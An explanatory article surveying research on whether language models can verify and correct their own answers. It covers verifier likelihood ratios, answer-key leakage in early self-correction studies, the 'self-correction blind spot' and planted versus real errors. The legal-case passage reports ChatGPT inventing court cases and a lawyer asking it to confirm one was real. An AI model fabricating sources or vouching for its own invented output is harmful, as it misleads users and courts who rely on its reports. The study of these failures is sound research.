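# Can a system verify itself, and what does biological proofreading say about the cost?

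## What does it mean for a system to check its own work?

Self-verification means having a system judge whether its own output is correct. The term comes up most often with large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a user can ask the model whether the answer it gave was right. Biology has a much older version of the problem. The molecular machinery that copies a cell's genetic material makes mistakes, and part of that machinery removes most of them.

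In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, check its own work. The model first answered 500 grade-school word problems and got 148 wrong. Li then showed it each wrong solution, together with the question, and asked "Is the solution correct?" The model flagged 15 of the 148 as incorrect.

The model's approval of a solution raises the chance that the solution is right by about two percentage points at most. Li does not report how often the model approved its right solutions, but even if it approved all 352, they would make up only 72.6% of its 485 approvals. Without any check, the model's overall score already puts the chance that a solution is right at 70.4%.

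GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did far better at flagging its wrong solutions on the same test, catching 137 of 168. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have caught all 168, so a verifier's record on wrong answers means little without its record on right ones.

### Who checks, and with what

The *generator* produces an answer or a copy, and the *verifier* accepts or rejects it. They can be separate systems or two roles of the same system. In Li's experiment, one model played both roles.

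*External feedback* is information about correctness from outside the model, such as a test run, a proof checker, a retrieved document or a person. A model that revises its own answer without such feedback is doing *intrinsic self-correction*. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* because a gain made with external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. For example, if a program crashes when someone runs it, the crash shows that something is wrong without the model having to notice.

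The difference had consequences in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury lawsuit in which the judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases, "Varghese", was real. In the sanctions order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge held his conflicting accounts of those queries against him. He would have had external feedback if he had looked the case up in a court database instead of asking the program that had produced the citation. Many similar cases have followed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a researcher's running list of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI.

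Ways to check a chatbot's answer range from asking the same chatbot again to searching a court database, and people differ on how many of the methods in between count as self-checking.

| Verifier | What it shares with the generator |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Its weights (the numbers that training fixed), its training data and the whole transcript that led to the answer |
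| The same model in a fresh context | Weights and training data, without the transcript |
| Another model of the same family | The developer, and usually much of the training data and method |
| An unrelated model | Perhaps some public training text |
| A tool, such as a test run or a database search | Nothing, unless the model wrote the test or the query |

These arrangements are harder to compare fairly than they look in the table, because changing the verifier usually changes several things at once. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had different reviewers look for them. The reviewer in the original session could see the request and the conversation, while the reviewer in a fresh session saw only the finished piece. Reviewers from other developers also differed from Claude in ability, so a better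 score for one of them may not come from its independence. Song adds that a different model doesn't guarantee different training data or different errors.

The boundary between a system and an outside checker is partly a matter of convention. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, treat a base model and its further-trained version as separate families because the two often behave very differently. Stav and colleagues count another model's opinion as external feedback. That definition is reasonable, but if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, its opinion isn't an independent check.

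### Detecting, locating and repairing

Detecting an error, finding the faulty step and producing the right answer are different abilities. Li measured them separately. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its wrong solutions, but when told to verify its solution and correct any errors, it reached the right answer in 29% of those cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 82% of its wrong solutions and corrected 27%. Li suggests that some models correct errors "accidentally" because the instruction makes them solve the problem again, and the second attempt sometimes succeeds whether or not they detected an error in the first.

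Li also had each model guess where its error lay and then used the guess as a hint. Haiku's repairs fell from 43 to 19, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 45 to 26, which suggests that a bad guess about location can be worse than none. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models in the study, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few cases to show whether hints helped or hurt it.

Locating an error accurately helps a model correct it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning one step at a time, identify the first faulty step, and continue from just before it. New attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when the kept steps were free of errors as when an error remained. Three other language models judged whether the kept steps were free of errors, so the figure is only as reliable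 as their consensus.

### What one acceptance is worth

Detection is the part that lends itself to exact treatment. The *true-accept rate*, β, is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. The *false-accept rate*, α, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

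odds after acceptance = odds before × β/α

The verifier keeps a fraction β of the right answers and a fraction α of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by β/α, the *likelihood ratio* of the check.

Suppose the generator is right half the time, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The odds of an answer being right rise from 1:1 before the check to 3:1 among accepted answers, so 75% of them are right. Since 60 of the 100 passed, each accepted answer takes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, attempts on average.

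The same calculation in probabilities, with p for the share of answers that are right before the check, is:

share right among accepted answers = βp / (βp + α(1 − p))

The denominator is the share of all answers that pass, so one divided by it gives the number of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that for any one problem this share is also a ceiling. If a system draws many candidate answers and submits one that passes, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

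The numbers in the example are close to measured ones. When Samanta and colleagues had models verify their own answers, the models flagged 75.7% of the wrong ones and accepted 74.9% of the right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition mathematics problems, for a ratio of about 2.5. It also cites a much stricter verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a ratio of about 30. With a generator that is right half the time, 97% of the answers this verifier accepts would be right, and each accepted answer would take an average of 3.2 attempts. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder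 to spot.

A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can be badly misleading. If 95 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that accepts everything gives 95 correct verdicts, but its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Lu and colleagues therefore use what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain is 25 percentage points in the worked example and zero for the verifier that accepts everything.

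"Right half the time" could mean that the generator has an even chance on every problem, or that it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Either way, 75% of accepted answers are right on a single pass. But if the system tries again after every rejection, it will keep producing wrong answers to the problems it cannot solve until the verifier accepts one. In the end every problem has an accepted answer, but only half of the answers are right, the same as without the check, and the average number of attempts per problem has risen to 2.2. Real models lie somewhere in between. In data that Iyengar analysed, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem on 27% of its attempts, but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A system that can give up after a few rejections accepts fewer of these wrong answers.

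### When checking does harm

If the same verifier checks a better generator, one that gets 95 of 100 answers right, it rejects on average 9.5 right answers (10%) and 3.5 wrong ones (70%). So about 73% of the rejected answers were already right. If the model revises all of them, revision helps only if more than about 73% of the revised answers are right. That may be hard even for a generator with a 95% success rate, because the rejected answers include most of the problems it just got wrong, and it can also change right answers to wrong ones when revising.

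Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the general formula. Write r for the share of rejected wrong answers that revision repairs, and d for the share of rejected right answers that it breaks. In the notation used here, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − p)(1 − α)r − p(1 − β)d

With the numbers above, the net change in accuracy is 0.035r − 0.095d. If revision repairs 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, it lowers accuracy overall once it breaks more than about 11% of the right ones.

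In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to reconsider every answer they had given, which amounts to using a verifier that rejects everything. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B initially got about 89% of answers right. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers but broke 5.4% of its right ones. Because it had far more right answers than wrong ones, it broke 159 and fixed only 122, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 BoolQ settings Zhang reports. This arithmetic makes that count plausible, but the count itself is less certain, because Zhang could recheck only two settings against the original paired records, both on another benchmark.

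The same base-rate problem affects people who act on a verifier's rejections. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated or garbled references in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7, without access to a database, flagged 90.6% of the bad references and 15.4% of the good ones. If an editor ran it over 10,000 references, 100 of them bad, it would flag about 91 bad references and 1,525 good ones. Its acceptance of a reference is strong evidence that the reference is good, with a likelihood ratio of about 9, but someone would still have to check more than 1,600 flagged references by hand.

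Living cells also discard good work and repeat attempts to achieve accuracy. They copy long molecules with imperfect parts, but more accurately than a single act of molecular recognition allows, partly because they use fuel to run a further test. Biologists call this mechanism kinetic proofreading. Cells are a useful comparison because researchers have measured how much energy and time this accuracy takes and how much material it wastes.

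## Do language models correct their own errors without outside feedback?

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. In Self-Refine, the best known method, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it using the criticism, often over several rounds. RCI and Reflexion, also from 2023, follow much the same pattern. If the gains were real, anyone could make a model more reliable by prompting it to review and revise its answers, without a database, a second model or a person to check them.

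In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed much of the gain in these results to the use of the answer key in some of the experiments. They also asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. One possible reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, as many people find when they reread their own writing.

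### The hidden answer key

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, which copied the earlier studies, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests included GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

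| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row that used the answer key and in no row that didn't. GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions from each dataset (100 for HotpotQA), so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets.

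The answer key inflates the result because it prevents the model from revising right answers. In the previous section's terms, it is a perfect verifier, with a true-accept rate of 1 and a false-accept rate of 0. Because the model revises only wrong answers, its accuracy can rise but cannot fall, however badly it judges its own work.

Even random guessing looks like self-correction under these rules. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. A program could replace each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four options, then pick again from the remaining three if that was wrong too. On average, it would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the answer key, less than two points more.

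Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost about half of its score on the same test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards another option. They therefore tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that told the model its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". The size of the loss varied with the wording, but none of the wordings raised a score. The smallest loss was on GSM8K, where GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

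A model told that its answer is wrong cannot always fix it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. A panel of three of these models judged all the items, using a list of existing test items for comparison. The model that had written a failed item then explained the failure, gave itself advice and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the new attempts that failed had the same kind of fault as before, such as copying an existing question. The rise is not evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because the panel, rather than the writing model alone, chose which items to rewrite and so kept the valid ones from being changed.

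In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the right answer to each question the models had got wrong, and asked them to write themselves a hint that did not reveal it. With the hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Part of this gain may have come from having a second try, since the models retried only the questions they had got wrong.

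### Weak first answers and extra attempts

Even without using the answer key, an experiment can also make self-correction look more effective than it is if the first answer is worse than it needs to be. In one of the Self-Refine tests, a model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the revision step had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. After they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first answers included 82% of them, and revision lowered the share to 75%.

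Revision also uses more computation than a single answer, and that computation can be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues tested a form of debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2% with the same number of responses.

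Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found problems in many studies. They argue that researchers had been mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. For instance, giving a model a search engine only for the revision doesn't test the second question, because the model could have used it for its first answer too.

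In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model prompted to give itself feedback had corrected its answers on general tasks under fair conditions. They allow for exceptions where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the list by answering a separate question about each person's birthplace. They conclude that models can usually revise an answer when they have reliable feedback, and that the hard part is producing that feedback.

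### Which tasks support a yes

The best recent evidence suggests that language models do correct their own errors on tasks that give them a list of explicit conditions to check. Stav and colleagues, whose definition of intrinsic self-correction the previous section cited, tested five models on six benchmarks in June 2026, with no tools, answer key or human help. (The model they list as Gemini Pro was Gemini 3 Pro Preview on some benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others.) They split one benchmark in two, giving 35 comparisons between first and revised answers. Revision raised the score in 31 of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

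The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x15 is false" and must find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the list. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65% on these puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. For every model, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

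The results were much less even on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Revision changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. That figure understates how often right answers were lost, because it is a percentage of all answers and some of the models had few right ones to begin with. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published counts, show the share of wrong answers that revision corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong.

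| Model and test | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

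On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 improved by 6.5 points even though it abandoned almost two thirds of its right answers. It had started with over six times as many wrong answers as right ones, so correcting a small share of the wrong ones more than made up for the loss. This looks more like answering the questions afresh than finding errors. On SAT, however, the models mostly kept their right answers and changed their wrong ones.

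Stav and colleagues also had two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate BBEH's 23 tasks for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. Film recommendation, which scored very low on both, lost 4.3 points. Verifiability doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because the largest, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, which scored 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability. In these puzzles, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

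The prompts may explain part of that gain. For the BBEH questions without answer options, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step, so some of the improvement may come from room to reason that the first prompt could also have given. Similarly, only the revision prompt for SAT told the model to go through the clauses one by one. The comparison is fairer on HLE, where the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gains there ranged from 1 to 7 points and were significant for two of the five models.

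Stav and colleagues did not test whether fresh attempts using the same computation would do as well as revision. As a rough estimate, suppose that a second, independent attempt at a SAT puzzle succeeds as often as the first, and that a perfect check picks out a correct solution if there is one. Mistral would then solve at most 57% of the puzzles, clearly less than the 65% it reached by revising. The same calculation gives limits of 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 95% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all slightly above what revision achieved. These three models' gains may still come from real error correction, but a second attempt might have done as well.

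A model may fail to check its answer properly even when the task is easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so anyone can verify a solution by doing the sum. Yet Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Output Critique* that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this game fell from 85% to 52% with the Self-Refine method. Over five tasks, including chess puzzles and competition mathematics, all four standard self-correction methods they tried lowered the average accuracy of both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Their own method, which has the model write out the problem's variables and constraints before solving it again, raised the averages by 3 and 5 points. Together with the SAT results, this suggests that the instruction has to lead the model to apply the conditions of the task, which a general request for criticism may not do.

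### Where the answer is mostly no

The evidence mostly suggests that language models don't correct their own errors on tasks with no clear conditions to check, such as reading comprehension and everyday knowledge. In the BoolQ example from the previous section, revision usually lowered accuracy. In the same study, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the BoolQ questions. All five lowered accuracy on average. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

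Revision has mixed results on math problems that lack a built-in check. In Zhang's data, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 settings on GSM8K but raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17% to 43%. Such a low starting score on grade-school problems suggests a weak first attempt, the same problem that Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier studies. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92%, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones.

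*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 self-correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench, but low starting scores also complicate its results. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 19% to 41%, but the starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing. On GSM8K, Self-Refine added 5.3 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start added 5.5. Each test set had only about 100 questions.

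In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion on six benchmarks with and without external tools. Without tools, it lowered average accuracy on five of them by 10 to 19 points, but with tools it raised accuracy on all six by 2 to 8 points.

### What happens over many rounds

If one round of revision helps, more rounds might help further, but only up to a point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula for accuracy over repeated rounds. Let g be the share of wrong answers that each round repairs and h the share of right answers that it breaks. If both stay the same from round to round, the formula amounts to:

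accuracy after t rounds = U − (1 − g − h)ᵗ × (U − starting accuracy), where U = g / (g + h)

Over repeated rounds of revision, accuracy moves towards U, the level at which each round breaks as many answers as it repairs. At the rates at which Mistral broke and repaired answers on SAT, U is 89%, so further rounds could raise its accuracy well above the 65% it reached after one round. For DeepSeek V3.1 on HLE, U is only 22%, and the model was already at 20% after one round. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the BBEH multiple-choice questions, U is 34%, just below the starting score of 35%, so repeated revision would not help.

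The rates probably change between rounds, because the errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to fix. The calculation for Mistral is therefore optimistic. But the formula explains how repeated revision can steadily lower a good model's accuracy. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, and to stay there it would have had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones.

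### What reasoning models do when they reflect

Many newer models revise their work without being asked. Developers train these reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and it often contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), such reflective steps often make up about a third or more of the reasoning, and the reasoning on harder problems does not reliably contain more of them.

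Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to find every place where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections either repeated the same wrong answer or kept a correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

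The 90% figure is weaker evidence against self-correction than it seems, because a model that has already found the right answer should keep it. The change in accuracy is a better measure. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That is a small gain for the computation used, but Huang and colleagues measured losses when they asked older models to revise.

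*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found even less correction in the checks that two open models made after answering. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could expose a mistake.

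Better instructions may help the same models correct more of their errors. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off its reasoning just after that answer, and prompted it to ask what had caused the failure and what it could do differently. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases. However, the researchers chose these cases because they knew the answers were wrong, so the experiment has the same advantage as the 2023 studies that used an answer key. The models could often solve the problems with help, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have known when to try again.

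Both studies of post-answer checks also leave out corrections made before the first answer. If a model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, Kang and colleagues count the result as a correct first try. Chen and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1, working on a geometry problem, found that the coordinates in the diagram's code gave a triangle with an area of 81, although the problem said that part of the triangle had an area of 288. It worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again without them. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of diagnosis as uncommon.

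Counting words such as "wait" would not solve the measurement problem. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, stopped two small reasoning models from using a list of these words and found that the models could still check and revise their work. Telling the smaller model to avoid the words raised its score from 28% to 33% on BIG-Bench Hard, an older relative of BBEH, but lowered it from 15% to 7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Checking within the first attempt may therefore be useful, and more common than the visible signs suggest, but none of these studies measures how much it contributes.

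### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train models to correct themselves. Kamoi and colleagues found that this worked in many tasks when there was enough training data, though many of the methods needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback written by people or stronger models. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correcting its own answers successfully. A model trained this way can revise its answers without outside feedback when someone uses it, but its training still depends on external feedback because the reward has to reflect which answers are correct.

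Training on examples of reflection can also improve a model without making it much better at correction. Kang and colleagues cut long solutions off after the first, second or later possible answer, up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on solutions with six possible answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with only one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflection for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples help by showing several ways to solve the same problem. The models may instead have learned to check their steps before giving a first answer, and the study's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

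Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose errors "run deeper". The data from Stav and colleagues support this only in part. On BBEH questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models corrected between 14% and 24%. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 25%, a larger share than three of the other four models did, and on SAT it corrected all its errors.

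Gemini 3 Pro is the strongest model in these experiments, but developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model than DeepSeek-R1, they found that it monitored its own reasoning more effectively. How much further models can improve depends partly on why they miss their errors, and in particular on whether they are worse at finding errors in their own text than in text from other sources.

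## Why do models miss their own errors, and do other models catch them?

A model may miss an error in its own answer because it never checked for it, even though it could have recognised it, just as a writer can overlook a typo that would be obvious in someone else's letter. Or it may lack a fact or skill it needs to recognise the error. A prompt or some extra training can get a model to check, but a model that lacks the knowledge needs new information or a different verifier. Experiments with planted errors mostly point to a failure to check, while those with errors that models actually made suggest that looking again would often not have helped.

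### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge to correct it.

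Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means the model is equally accurate whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. For example, on a set of very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

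The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. This table shows their average accuracy on three sets of errors. The last column gives the result when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions such as "1 + 1" | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
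| Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes from another model's mathematics solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely around these averages. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B recovered from fewer than 1%.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives the models no information about the problem, so they must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But it does hint that something is wrong, and every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how many right answers a model would change if someone added "Wait" to all its replies.

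### Why a model might not check

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers train chatbots on examples of good answers, which rarely show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. In five collections of such examples, at least three quarters of the examples contained none of the words Tsui counted as signs of correction, such as "wait" and "however". In OpenThoughts3, a collection of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 170 such words.

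To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, which shrank its blind spot by 76%. On the GSM8K problems, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. A small part of the reduction therefore came from the model getting worse at correcting users. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a habit of checking rather than how to solve the problems.

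Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. When the error was in its own reply, it reached the right answer in 84% of cases with reasoning and 12% without. Both modes use the same weights, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models by comparing their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The activations differed in a consistent way depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. When Tsui shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards their state for a user's message, its accuracy on the GSM8K errors in its own replies rose from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random shift of the same size left it below 3%. The targeted shift closed less than half of the accuracy gap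 between the two positions, and "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so at least one other mechanism seems to be involved.

These experiments don't show that models are biased in favour of text they wrote, because the position of the error also differs. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, whereas an error in the model's own reply may come where the reply would normally end. In one of Tsui's examples, the reply states that 1 + 1 is 3 and the model stops there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the error's position from whom it is attributed to, and limits the claim to the roles of user and model in a conversation. If position explains the difference, asking the model to review its answer in a new message might remove much of the blind spot.

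A small experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 fits that possibility. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had the model look for 150 planted errors. It found 28% of them in the original session and 27% in a fresh one. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its advantage on a score combining detection and false alarms was not statistically significant. When asked for a second review in the original session, the model found 23%.

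### Planted errors and real ones

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so Tsui warns against reading it as the share of its own mistakes that a model could fix if it checked for them. To test real errors, Tsui took ones that three small open models had made themselves and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, and calls the reason they missed the rest ambiguous. The models may have lacked the knowledge, or may have failed to use it even when the error appeared to be someone else's. The lower bound may be a little too high, since a model can succeed on a new attempt without having detected the error.

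Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted GSM8K errors in the user's message, but only 10% of its own real errors on a collection of mathematics problems. Many of those problems were harder than GSM8K's, but leaving out the two olympiad-level sets raised the figure only to 12%. A large difference is to be expected, because planted errors can be in problems the model would normally solve, while its real errors come from problems it has already failed.

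Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that training models to recognise planted errors doesn't reliably help them recognise real ones. They trained small models on worked solutions containing planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on errors made by a copy of the same starting model trained only on correct solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, a version of Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the copy's errors. On four-digit multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the copy's.

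The planted errors in the multiplication task closely resembled the real ones. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 real errors, at least 95% of the real errors appeared among them digit for digit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the context in which the errors occur. A real error occurs where the preceding text has made the wrong step a likely continuation for that model, and that text is still there when the model checks, whereas a planted error can occur anywhere. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the twin's multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error.

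### Verifiers from the same family and from others

If a model's training and context lead it to repeat an error when it checks its own answer, a model with different training might catch it. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the verifier accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families.

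The differences come largely from verifiers accepting wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were. A model accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, even if they came from different families.

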